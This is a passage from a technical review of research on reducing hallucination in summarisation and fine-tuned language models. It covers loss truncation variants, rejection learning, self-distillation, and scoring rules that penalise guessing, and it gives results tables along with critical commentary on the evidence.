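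| Rejection learning | 39.1% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 45.1 |

Cao and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of dropping tokens over dropping whole references. At 50%, the setting that Goyal and colleagues used, dropping whole references did about as well on sentences and slightly better on entities. For token dropping at this setting, Cao and colleagues evaluated the model that Goyal and colleagues had released, so a poor reimplementation does not explain the result. The released model also copied more than the ordinary model, contrary to the original result. At 70%, the two classifiers gave conflicting results on whether the summaries improved, and ROUGE fell sharply.

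Cao and colleagues point to a weakness in dropping tokens. If training ignores a token such as "2018", the model never learns what to write there instead, but it still has to write something when it reaches a similar point in the summary of a new article.

Their own method, rejection learning, adds an extra token to the vocabulary that means "reject". Slightly rearranged, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \left[(1 - r_t)\,\ell_t + \alpha \log \frac{1}{1 - r_t}\right]$$

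where $r_t$ is the probability of the reject token at position $t$, and $\ell_t$ is the log loss of the reference token when only the ordinary tokens compete. Rejecting reduces the first term but adds a penalty, whose size depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the value in the main experiments, rejecting lowers the loss only if the reference token has a probability below about 0.37. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the best choice is to reject with a probability of 0.78, which lowers the loss from 4.61 to 2.53.

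High loss still triggers rejection, but unlike in truncation, the model has to predict the rejection before it sees the reference token, so it has to learn which contexts tend to come before unsupported details. Cao and colleagues applied the loss only to named entities, then tested the model on entities that people had already labelled in another BART model's summaries. The model predicted rejection for 77.6% of the 134 false and unsupported entities and 13.0% of the 583 supported ones.

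The reject token never appears in a finished summary, but it can help to choose between candidate summaries. Heavily penalising candidates with likely rejections lowered the share of false entities further, to 10.8%, but also lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.7 points. In a human comparison on 150 articles, which used a milder penalty, annotators preferred the new summaries to the ordinary model's by 39.3% to 23.3%. They preferred them to token truncation's by 32.0% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reject clean references that are merely difficult, such as a summary that requires arithmetic.

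### Giving improbable tokens less weight

A less drastic option is to keep every token but reduce the influence of the improbable ones. The method in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, called TaiLr, does this with the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{p_t}{\gamma + (1 - \gamma)\,p_t}\,\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the reference token and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the weight is always 1, which gives ordinary log loss, and at $\gamma = 1$ it equals the token's probability. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.09. The program treats the weight as a fixed number when it updates the model. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by making a difficult token even less probable.

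The formula comes from an attempt to minimise total variation distance more directly than Kang and Hashimoto did. The distance between the distributions of whole outputs is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token, so reducing the token-level distances is enough. But the true distribution of the next token is unknown, and the training data usually contain only one example of it. TaiLr replaces the true distribution with a mixture that gives a share $\gamma$ to the reference token and the rest to the model's own predictions. A small $\gamma$ lowers the variance of this estimate, which matters most where many continuations are possible. The best value was 0.1 for translation, 0.8 for Gigaword headlines and 0.00001 for stories.

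In practice, TaiLr is milder than its formula alone would be, because it also sets a minimum weight for each token. In the translation experiment the minimum was 0.3, so every token with a probability below about 0.04 got that weight instead of one closer to zero. Without this minimum, an untrained model would learn almost nothing, because it assigns a low probability to every token.

On German-English translation, TaiLr scored 35.05 BLEU, compared with 34.27 for log loss and 34.48 for loss truncation. On Gigaword, TaiLr scored 36.24 ROUGE-L, compared with 35.70 for log loss and 35.85 for loss truncation. Unlikelihood training did worse than log loss on both tasks. Loss truncation worked best when it dropped 10% of examples in translation and 20% on Gigaword, well below the 60% in Kang and Hashimoto's main experiment.

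None of these scores measures hallucination. The paper gives sample headlines for an article about a survey that found American coffee drinkers average three cups a day. The log loss model produced a headline saying that coffee is good for you, loss truncation produced one about people drinking more coffee, and only TaiLr and one other method included the three-cup figure. The example is encouraging, but the researchers selected it.

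A test on artificial captions is more informative about exposure bias. A small network generated the captions, so the true probabilities were known. The excess accumulated error, measured using Arora and colleagues' method, was 40.1% with log loss and 8.6% with TaiLr. TaiLr uses teacher forcing throughout, so in this simple setting a model could accumulate fewer errors without training on its own output.

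### Equal loss, different confidence

TaiLr and loss truncation both use only the probability of the reference token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, argue that the probabilities of the other tokens matter too. A reference token with low probability is probably fine if the model has spread the probability over a dozen synonyms that would fit equally well, but it is more suspect if the model has put nearly all the probability on a different token.

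Their measure, the error norm, is the distance between the model's predictions and a distribution that puts everything on the reference token:

$$q_t = \sqrt{(1 - p_t)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y_t} P(k \mid x, y_{<t})^2}$$

Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.1, so its log loss is 2.30. If one other token has the remaining 0.9, the error norm is $\sqrt{0.81 + 0.81} \approx 1.27$. If ninety tokens share it evenly, the error norm is $\sqrt{0.81 + 0.009} \approx 0.90$. The two norms differ because the error norm squares the difference for each token. The absolute differences would add up to 1.8 in both cases, and Li and colleagues prove that such a sum always ranks tokens exactly as log loss does.

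One version of the method drops the 10% of tokens with the highest error norm. Another drops every token above a fixed threshold between 1.35 and 1.4. The maximum error norm is about 1.41, so this version drops only extreme cases, and even the confident mistake in the example would stay in the training data. At 1.35, it drops a token only if the model gives that token a probability below about 0.05 and puts almost all the rest on a single alternative. A practical advantage of the fixed threshold is that it drops nothing until the model has learned enough to be confident, because an untrained model spreads its predictions thinly, which gives every token an error norm of about 1.

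Li and colleagues compared error norm truncation with log loss, loss truncation and TaiLr by adding bad pairs to a million English-French sentence pairs. In one experiment, the added translations were copies of the English source. When the bad pairs amounted to half the size of the clean data, BLEU was 28.6 with log loss, 29.4 with loss truncation, 30.3 with TaiLr and 32.4 with error norm truncation. With a fifth as many bad pairs, all three alternatives scored below log loss. The differences were smaller when the added translations had the right words in random order. At the highest level of this noise, BLEU was 35.5 with log loss and 36.4 with error norm truncation.

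There is little evidence that error norm truncation reduces hallucination in summaries, and Li and colleagues report no hallucination rates. They marked the unsupported tokens in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and plotted the error norm and log loss for clean and unsupported tokens. The two groups overlap less with the error norm than with log loss, but the paper doesn't report how many tokens each measure would classify correctly. On CNN/DM, error norm truncation raised BART's ROUGE-L slightly, from 40.36 to 40.72, while TaiLr lowered it to 39.07.

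Judging by its formula, error norm truncation may have trouble with extrinsic hallucinations. If a reference contains an unsupported weekday and the model spreads its probability evenly over all seven days, the error norm is 0.93, about the same as for a harmless choice between synonyms. With an unsupported first name, the probability would also be spread over many alternatives. The method should be better at catching references that contradict the model's predictions than references that add an unpredictable detail.

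### Five datasets, very different results

The most direct test of truncation against hallucination comes from Flores and Cohan, in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*. Besides CNN/DM and XSum, they used three datasets for rewriting text in simpler language: Cochrane (medical abstracts), MedEasi (medical sentences) and ASSET (general sentences). They fine-tuned the same version of BART on each. An output counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one name, number, date or, in the medical data, condition that a program could not find in the source. The hallucination rates were:

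| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Entity-based truncation | Unsupported sentences removed | Whole examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DM | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

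Loss truncation reduced the number of hallucinated outputs by almost 90% on MedEasi and more than a third on Cochrane, but by only about 6% on XSum. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little. On MedEasi, which has about 300 test outputs, the difference between 4.6% and 7.0% is also within sampling error.

A common kind of noise in Cochrane is a closing sentence that states how recent the evidence is, using a date missing from the abstract. The ordinary model learned to add such sentences and ended one summary by claiming that its evidence was up to date as of February 2019. The model trained with loss truncation left that sentence out.

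The rate also depended on the model. With loss truncation, Flan-T5, another pretrained model, had rates of 25.7% on CNN/DM and 60.9% on XSum, well below BART's. Flores and Cohan do not report results for Flan-T5 without truncation, so it is unclear how much truncation contributed.

### Overlapping losses

To find out why the results differed so much, Flores and Cohan compared the losses of noisy references (those with an unsupported entity) and clean ones after one pass through the data. They also compared the losses of unsupported and supported entities within the noisy references:

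| Dataset | Noisy references | Clean references | Unsupported entities | Supported entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
| CNN/DM | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

Noisy references had a higher average loss than clean ones on every dataset, but individual losses vary so much that the two groups overlap heavily. Any cut-off low enough to remove most of the noisy references therefore also removes many clean ones. The relative gap between the two averages is largest on MedEasi, where truncation worked best, and smallest on XSum, where it worked worst. This suggests that truncation works better when the gap is larger, but five datasets are too few to be conclusive, and ASSET does not fit the pattern well because truncation achieved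 little there despite a fairly large gap.

The losses of whole references are suspiciously low. An average of 0.043 per token would mean that the model typically gave each token of an XSum summary a probability of about 96%, which is hard to believe. The averages may include padding tokens, which are added to bring short references to a common length and which a model learns to predict almost perfectly. If so, the real gaps between noisy and clean references may be larger than these figures show.

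On XSum, unsupported entities had a lower loss than supported ones, the opposite of what loss truncation requires. This may be because Flores and Cohan began every experiment with a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum with ordinary log loss. By Goyal and colleagues' account, such a model has trained long enough to learn the unsupported details. Some of those details are also easy to guess. For example, one XSum article describes a fire at a Holiday Inn on Hope Street without naming the city, and the reference summary places it in Belfast, which a model trained on a lot of British news might easily predict.

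### Counting only the entities

Unsupported entities stood out more clearly than whole references on the other four datasets. Flores and Cohan therefore changed the score that decides which references to ignore, so that it adds up the losses of entity tokens only:

$$s(y) = -\sum_{t\,:\,y_t \text{ in an entity}} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the score is above the cut-off, training ignores the whole reference, as before. On Cochrane, this cut the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 20.6%. But ordinary truncation had already lowered ROUGE-L from 44.7 to 37.6, and this method lowered it further, to 21.8. A sample output is partly garbled, comparing "transcervical amnioinfusion" with "no amnioticinfusion".

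Because the score is a sum, it also penalises references for having many entities. By the averages in the table, a Cochrane reference with five supported entity tokens scores 1.66, slightly more than a reference with a single unsupported token. The model therefore learns mostly from references with few names, numbers and dates. If it writes fewer entities as a result, it will have fewer chances to get one wrong, which could explain both the low hallucination rate and the low ROUGE score.

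The apparent success on ASSET, where the rate fell from 14.2% to 6.9%, is doubtful. The paper reports the same ROUGE-L (45.1) and simplification score (37.9) for the entity-based version on ASSET as on MedEasi. Every other ASSET model has a ROUGE-L between 77 and 87, so at least part of that row is probably a copying mistake. On CNN/DM and XSum, the entity-based version did worse than ordinary truncation. The cut-off was also set differently on those two datasets and ASSET, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using entities.

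### Cleaning the data instead

A program that recognises unsupported entities can also filter them out before training, so there is no need to guess from the loss which examples contain them. Flores and Cohan tried removing either the reference sentences with unsupported entities or the whole examples. On CNN/DM, removing sentences was the best method by far, cutting the hallucination rate from 68.1% to 32.0% and raising ROUGE-L from 29.9 to 34.5. On Cochrane, removing whole examples left only 245 of 3,568, but the model trained on those 245 hallucinated less than the one trained with loss truncation, though its ROUGE-L was also lower (31.9).

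Cleaning did little on XSum, where the rate stayed near 70%. The starting model had already learned from the noisy references, and one pass through cleaner data may not undo that. The cleaning also seems to have been incomplete. The entity check found a problem in 83 of 100 XSum test references, but cleaning removed only 46% of the training examples.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a BART model that had not previously been trained on their dataset of *New York Times* articles and summaries. The model trained on all the data named a person who was not in the article in 18.05% of its summaries. Removing the 23,000 training examples with the same fault reduced this to 7.14%, and ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 44.54 to 44.94. The same program selected the examples and scored the summaries, so any kind of error it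 missed in the training data would also go undetected in the summaries.

Cleaning can remove only the unsupported parts of a reference. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained a detector on examples of factual errors, used it to find unsupported tokens in XSum references, and ignored only those tokens in the loss. The method is a form of token truncation that uses a detector instead of the loss to select which tokens to ignore. It produced more factual summaries than ordinary training or loss truncation, although the same detector was also one of the measures used to evaluate factuality.

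Such checks exist for names, but many errors have no ready-made detector. Ladhak and colleagues devised a method that needs only a few corrected mistakes. They took 20 summaries with invented people and corrected them by hand. Starting from the same model, they trained one copy for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another on the wrong ones. They then scored every training example by the difference between its losses under the two copies:

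$$S(x', y') = \ell(x', y'; \theta_{\text{corrected}}) - \ell(x', y'; \theta_{\text{wrong}})$$

An example with a high score becomes harder to predict when the model learns to avoid the mistake, so that example probably taught the model the mistake. The score still depends on the loss, but a reference that is difficult for some other reason should have a high loss under both copies of the model, so the two losses largely cancel out. A classifier trained on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples then selected which examples to remove.

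To test whether the scores found the right examples, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum, for instance by changing "England" to "China" in some references. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, their method averaged 93 over four such changes, while the best older method, a text search for similar examples, averaged 13. The comparison did not include loss truncation. On the *New York Times* data, removing 20,000 examples lowered the rate of invented people from 18.05% to 11.90%, a smaller drop than the direct check achieved by removing about as many. Removing 50,000 lowered the rate to 5.24%, but ROUGE-L fell by two points.

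## 2024 to 2026: fine-tuning language models without losing known facts

A large language model can answer a question without a source text by using what its weights retain from pretraining. Fine-tuning can damage that memory. In research on this problem, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Researchers judge the answer only by whether it is true, because there is no source to compare it with.

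The suspected cause resembles a noisy reference, in that fine-tuning examples written by people can contain facts the model has not learned. Suppose the question in one example is where Benedict is, and the answer is Hubbard County. A model that has never learned this still lowers its log loss by giving that answer. It may learn the fact, or it may learn to name a plausible county whenever it is unsure.

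### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first had to find out which facts it knew. For each question, they prompted the model with ten different sets of four worked examples. With each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

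| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems accurate. Even after fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

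Next, they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). No test question appeared in training, so the model had to answer from what it had learned before this training.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set made hardly any difference. Accuracy then fell as the model learned them. A simple regression describes the pattern well:

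$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. For a training set that is half unknown, the formula predicts that learning all the unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end of training.

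The forgotten facts included some that the model had known very well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of this damage. But a model trained only on highly known facts did worse overall than one trained on maybe known facts (40.5% against 43.6%), mainly because it scored lower on maybe known test questions.

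### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of the test questions at its best point and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 epochs. Over all the test questions, the best-point result works out to about 36% right, 22% wrong and 41% unanswered, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary model.

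Another 2024 experiment, by Kang and colleagues (not the Kang of loss truncation), may explain why relabelling works. As Gekhman and colleagues summarise it, when given an unfamiliar question, a fine-tuned model imitates the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. It should therefore produce "I don't know" if it was trained on that answer, but a specific name if it was trained on specific names.

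Gekhman and colleagues' results come from one model and very short answers. They note that filtering out unknown facts would be harder for long texts, where one answer can contain many facts. Even so, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models took the finding into account and matched their fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining.

### Self-distillation

Filtering and early stopping don't help much when a developer wants the model to learn the new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as forgetting and apply a method from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on a series of tasks.

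They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training set had 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as the country a place is in or the language of a written work. They measured forgetting on a separate set of highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% within two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers trained only on the known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

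Self-distillation adds a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the same model. The researchers train the model on the known facts for one epoch, which teaches it the question format, and freeze a copy as the teacher. They then continue training the model, now the student, on all 16,000 facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{*}_j/\tau)\;\|\;\mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\right)$$

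averaged over the examples in each batch. $L_{\text{task}}$ is ordinary log loss. In the second term, $z^{*}_j$ and $z_j$ are the scores that the teacher and the student give to every word in the vocabulary at position $j$, and $n$ is the number of positions. The KL divergence mainly penalises the student for taking probability away from words that the teacher considers likely.

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Kaplan and colleagues set it to 1. They set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.5, which concentrates the comparison on the most likely words. The factor $\tau^2$ roughly offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the training signal.

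The student can learn the new facts even though the penalty also applies to them and the teacher is wrong about them. Suppose the teacher gives the correct new answer no probability and gives its most probable answer, which is wrong, 0.4. If $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the loss is lowest when the student gives the correct answer 0.5 and the wrong one 0.2. The correct answer is still the most probable, so greedy decoding selects it. At $\tau = 0.5$, the probability of the correct answer that minimises the loss is also at least 0.5. The effect is similar to label smoothing, except that the probability withheld from the reference is distributed according to the teacher's predictions instead of evenly over the vocabulary.

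Self-distillation kept accuracy on the held-out facts at 90.8%, about two points below the peak, and the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Using a frozen copy from before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts, while a copy taken after more epochs had already started to lose old facts. A larger $\lambda$ protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

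The results held for two larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They scored 85% to 86% on held-out facts after ordinary fine-tuning and about 95% after self-distillation.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. In the small model, accuracy on maybe known facts fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 58% with self-distillation. The order of the methods reversed for weakly known facts, where training only on highly known facts cut accuracy from about 16% to below 5%, while ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation both left it near 14%. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a training set of only the best-known facts is not the safest choice.

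Other forms of distillation have been used for different purposes. Müller and colleagues tried defensive distillation in translation, replacing the references entirely with the teacher's outputs. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) replaces the single correct token in fine-tuning with a teacher's full set of probabilities, and reports lower hallucination rates than ordinary fine-tuning. Its tests were on summarisation, where hallucinations are judged against the source, so they do not show whether the method protects remembered facts.

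### Penalties on the weights

Self-distillation constrains what the model predicts. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with several methods that constrain the weights:

- Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero.
- An L2 penalty can instead pull them towards their values in an earlier copy of the model.
- Elastic weight consolidation, which Korakakis and Vlachos used with scheduled sampling, does the same but holds important weights more tightly.
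- Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 64 has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

The table gives each method at its best setting, along with two controls:

| Training | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
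| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty towards an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Training only on known facts | 95.8% | – |

The best weight method recovered about five points, and self-distillation recovered about thirteen. Stronger penalties did not close the gap. With a much heavier penalty, elastic weight consolidation reached 86.9% on the held-out facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

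Elastic weight consolidation ideally estimates each weight's importance from the pretraining data. Kaplan and colleagues did not have that data, so they used a sample of the known training facts, which put the method at some disadvantage here.

### Freezing part of the network

Freezing most of the weights may be enough to preserve known facts when a developer wants to teach a model a format or style but no new facts. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as training the whole model.

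How much a model forgets may depend less on which layers are trained than on how much it learns. When researchers trained one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 91.8%. When they trained the other part, it learned 24.2% and its accuracy was 88.3%. Forgetting grew with the number of new facts learned, whichever weights the researchers trained.

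The paper is inconsistent about the attention layers. Its tables show that training all of them is safe, but one appendix says that forgetting is prevented only when training is limited to a single component of them. Anyone using the method should check the held-out accuracy of their own model.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Lists of isolated facts are unlike normal fine-tuning data. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written responses, in which facts appear only in passing. They measured forgetting with 229 questions about facts that the model had known well. A larger model also compared the responses to 200 instructions with reference responses, and the last column gives the share it preferred (counting ties as half):

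| Training | Known facts at the end | Preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Training only the attention layers | 86.0% | 47.2% |

These results point in the same direction as the main experiment, but the evidence is much weaker. The difference between 79.5% and 85.2% is 13 questions, and 200 instructions are too few to distinguish 47% from 52%. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 86.9% accuracy after three epochs, the highest in any run, before falling to 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping after the third epoch would have preserved the facts as well as either remedy did, but the researchers' check on response quality selected the fourth.

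### Bergadena and the random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for why learning that one place is in Greece can make a model forget where another place is. The model may learn to answer without any basis, which is how Gekhman and colleagues interpreted their results. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or the new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things.

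To separate these, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both. The model learned all the invented facts in every case, even with a million of them.

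Adding a million places with name-like labels lowered accuracy on real, held-out places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by no more than four points at any scale. Limited capacity alone would not produce this difference, because both kinds of label add the same number of facts.

The researchers then made intermediate labels by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the labels were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

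| Label | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that similarity matters, but it is weaker evidence against the habit explanation than Kaplan and colleagues suggest. A model can easily tell a random identifier from a city, so it could learn to answer questions about identifiers without a basis and leave its behaviour on cities unchanged. The more the labels resemble cities, the harder it would be for the model to tell them from real ones. A habit of answering without a basis that spreads to similar questions would therefore produce much the same results.

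Gekhman and colleagues' own data are also compatible with both views. Learning unknown facts about locations, for example, harmed answers to unrelated kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation. But the effect was smaller on those questions, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 on the kinds of question used in training.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a different mechanism, citing work showing that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. If this were the main cause of forgetting, training on random identifiers should do more damage when the answers are real countries than when they are meaningless codes. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with a million facts, the drop was about four points with both kinds of answer.

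### Why similar names would interfere

Kaplan and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of the interference. It treats the network's factual memory as a single matrix $W$ that links a vector $k_x$ for each subject $x$ to a vector $u$ for its answer. The score of a possible answer $y$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Now let it take one training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. To a first approximation, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ changes by

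$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote a product that is large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. If a step raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 2 and the overlap with Milan is 0.7, it also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 1.4. The model loses the fact that Milan is in Italy once the score of "Greece", or of another wrong country, exceeds the score of "Italy".

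With many new facts, some of these changes cancel. In the model, the chance of forgetting an old fact depends on its original lead over the next answer, divided by a quantity that grows with the square root of

$$S = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$$

This would explain why penalties on the weights did so little. They limit the size of an update regardless of which old facts it affects, whereas the KL term directly penalises changes to the scores of likely answers. A further experiment supports this explanation. Applying the KL term only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, 0.05% of the vocabulary, reduced forgetting to about three points, while applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about ten points, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

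The formula does not fit the results if the measured similarities are used directly. No overlap can exceed 1, so $S$ is at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. For a million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45, it is at least 200,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused at most four points, compared with about ten for the places. One possible reason is that all the representations share a common component, which makes even unrelated subjects look similar. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but this comparison tests a prediction of that kind.

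### Why log loss leads to guessing

Self-distillation can preserve what a model knows, but it does not help with questions the model could never answer, because the student is trained to stay close to all of the teacher's outputs, including its guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) addresses these questions. It counts any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, whether or not the model once knew the correct answer.

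They argue that log loss would produce such errors even if every statement in the training data were true. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. The test for this classifier is an equal mixture of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones. For any model,

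$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the last two terms are negligible, at least 40% of what the model generates is false. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small for facts like birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers for each right one.

The term $\delta$ measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the log loss changes when the model's probabilities for those statements are multiplied by a common factor and the rest are rescaled to fit. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small rescaling in the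 right direction would lower the loss, so training tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that avoids errors on unlearnable facts must have a large $\delta$, so it cannot be at the minimum of log loss.

For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

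The result limits what data cleaning can achieve. Loss truncation and filtering remove false or unsupported statements, but the bound holds even when the training data contains none. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because the bound applies to models that log loss has left well calibrated. A program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions and returns "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. Later training can move a model towards this behaviour if its loss or reward favours abstaining over a wrong answer.

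### Penalising wrong answers

Most tests do not favour abstaining. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
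| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model would also have scored lower on accuracy than the ordinary one, at 36% against 43%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala says that post-training has the same flaw when it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

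Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and giving zero for abstaining. At $t = 0.75$ the deduction is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is +0.2, so it should answer. A developer could use the same rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. The rejection learning that Cao and colleagues applied to summaries is similar because its loss favours the reject token when the reference token is improbable enough.

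The proposal applies to tests, and the experiment in the later journal version changes only the prompts and the scoring. In that version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but lowered accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Under scoring equivalent to deducting one point per error, which was stated in the prompt, the same check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

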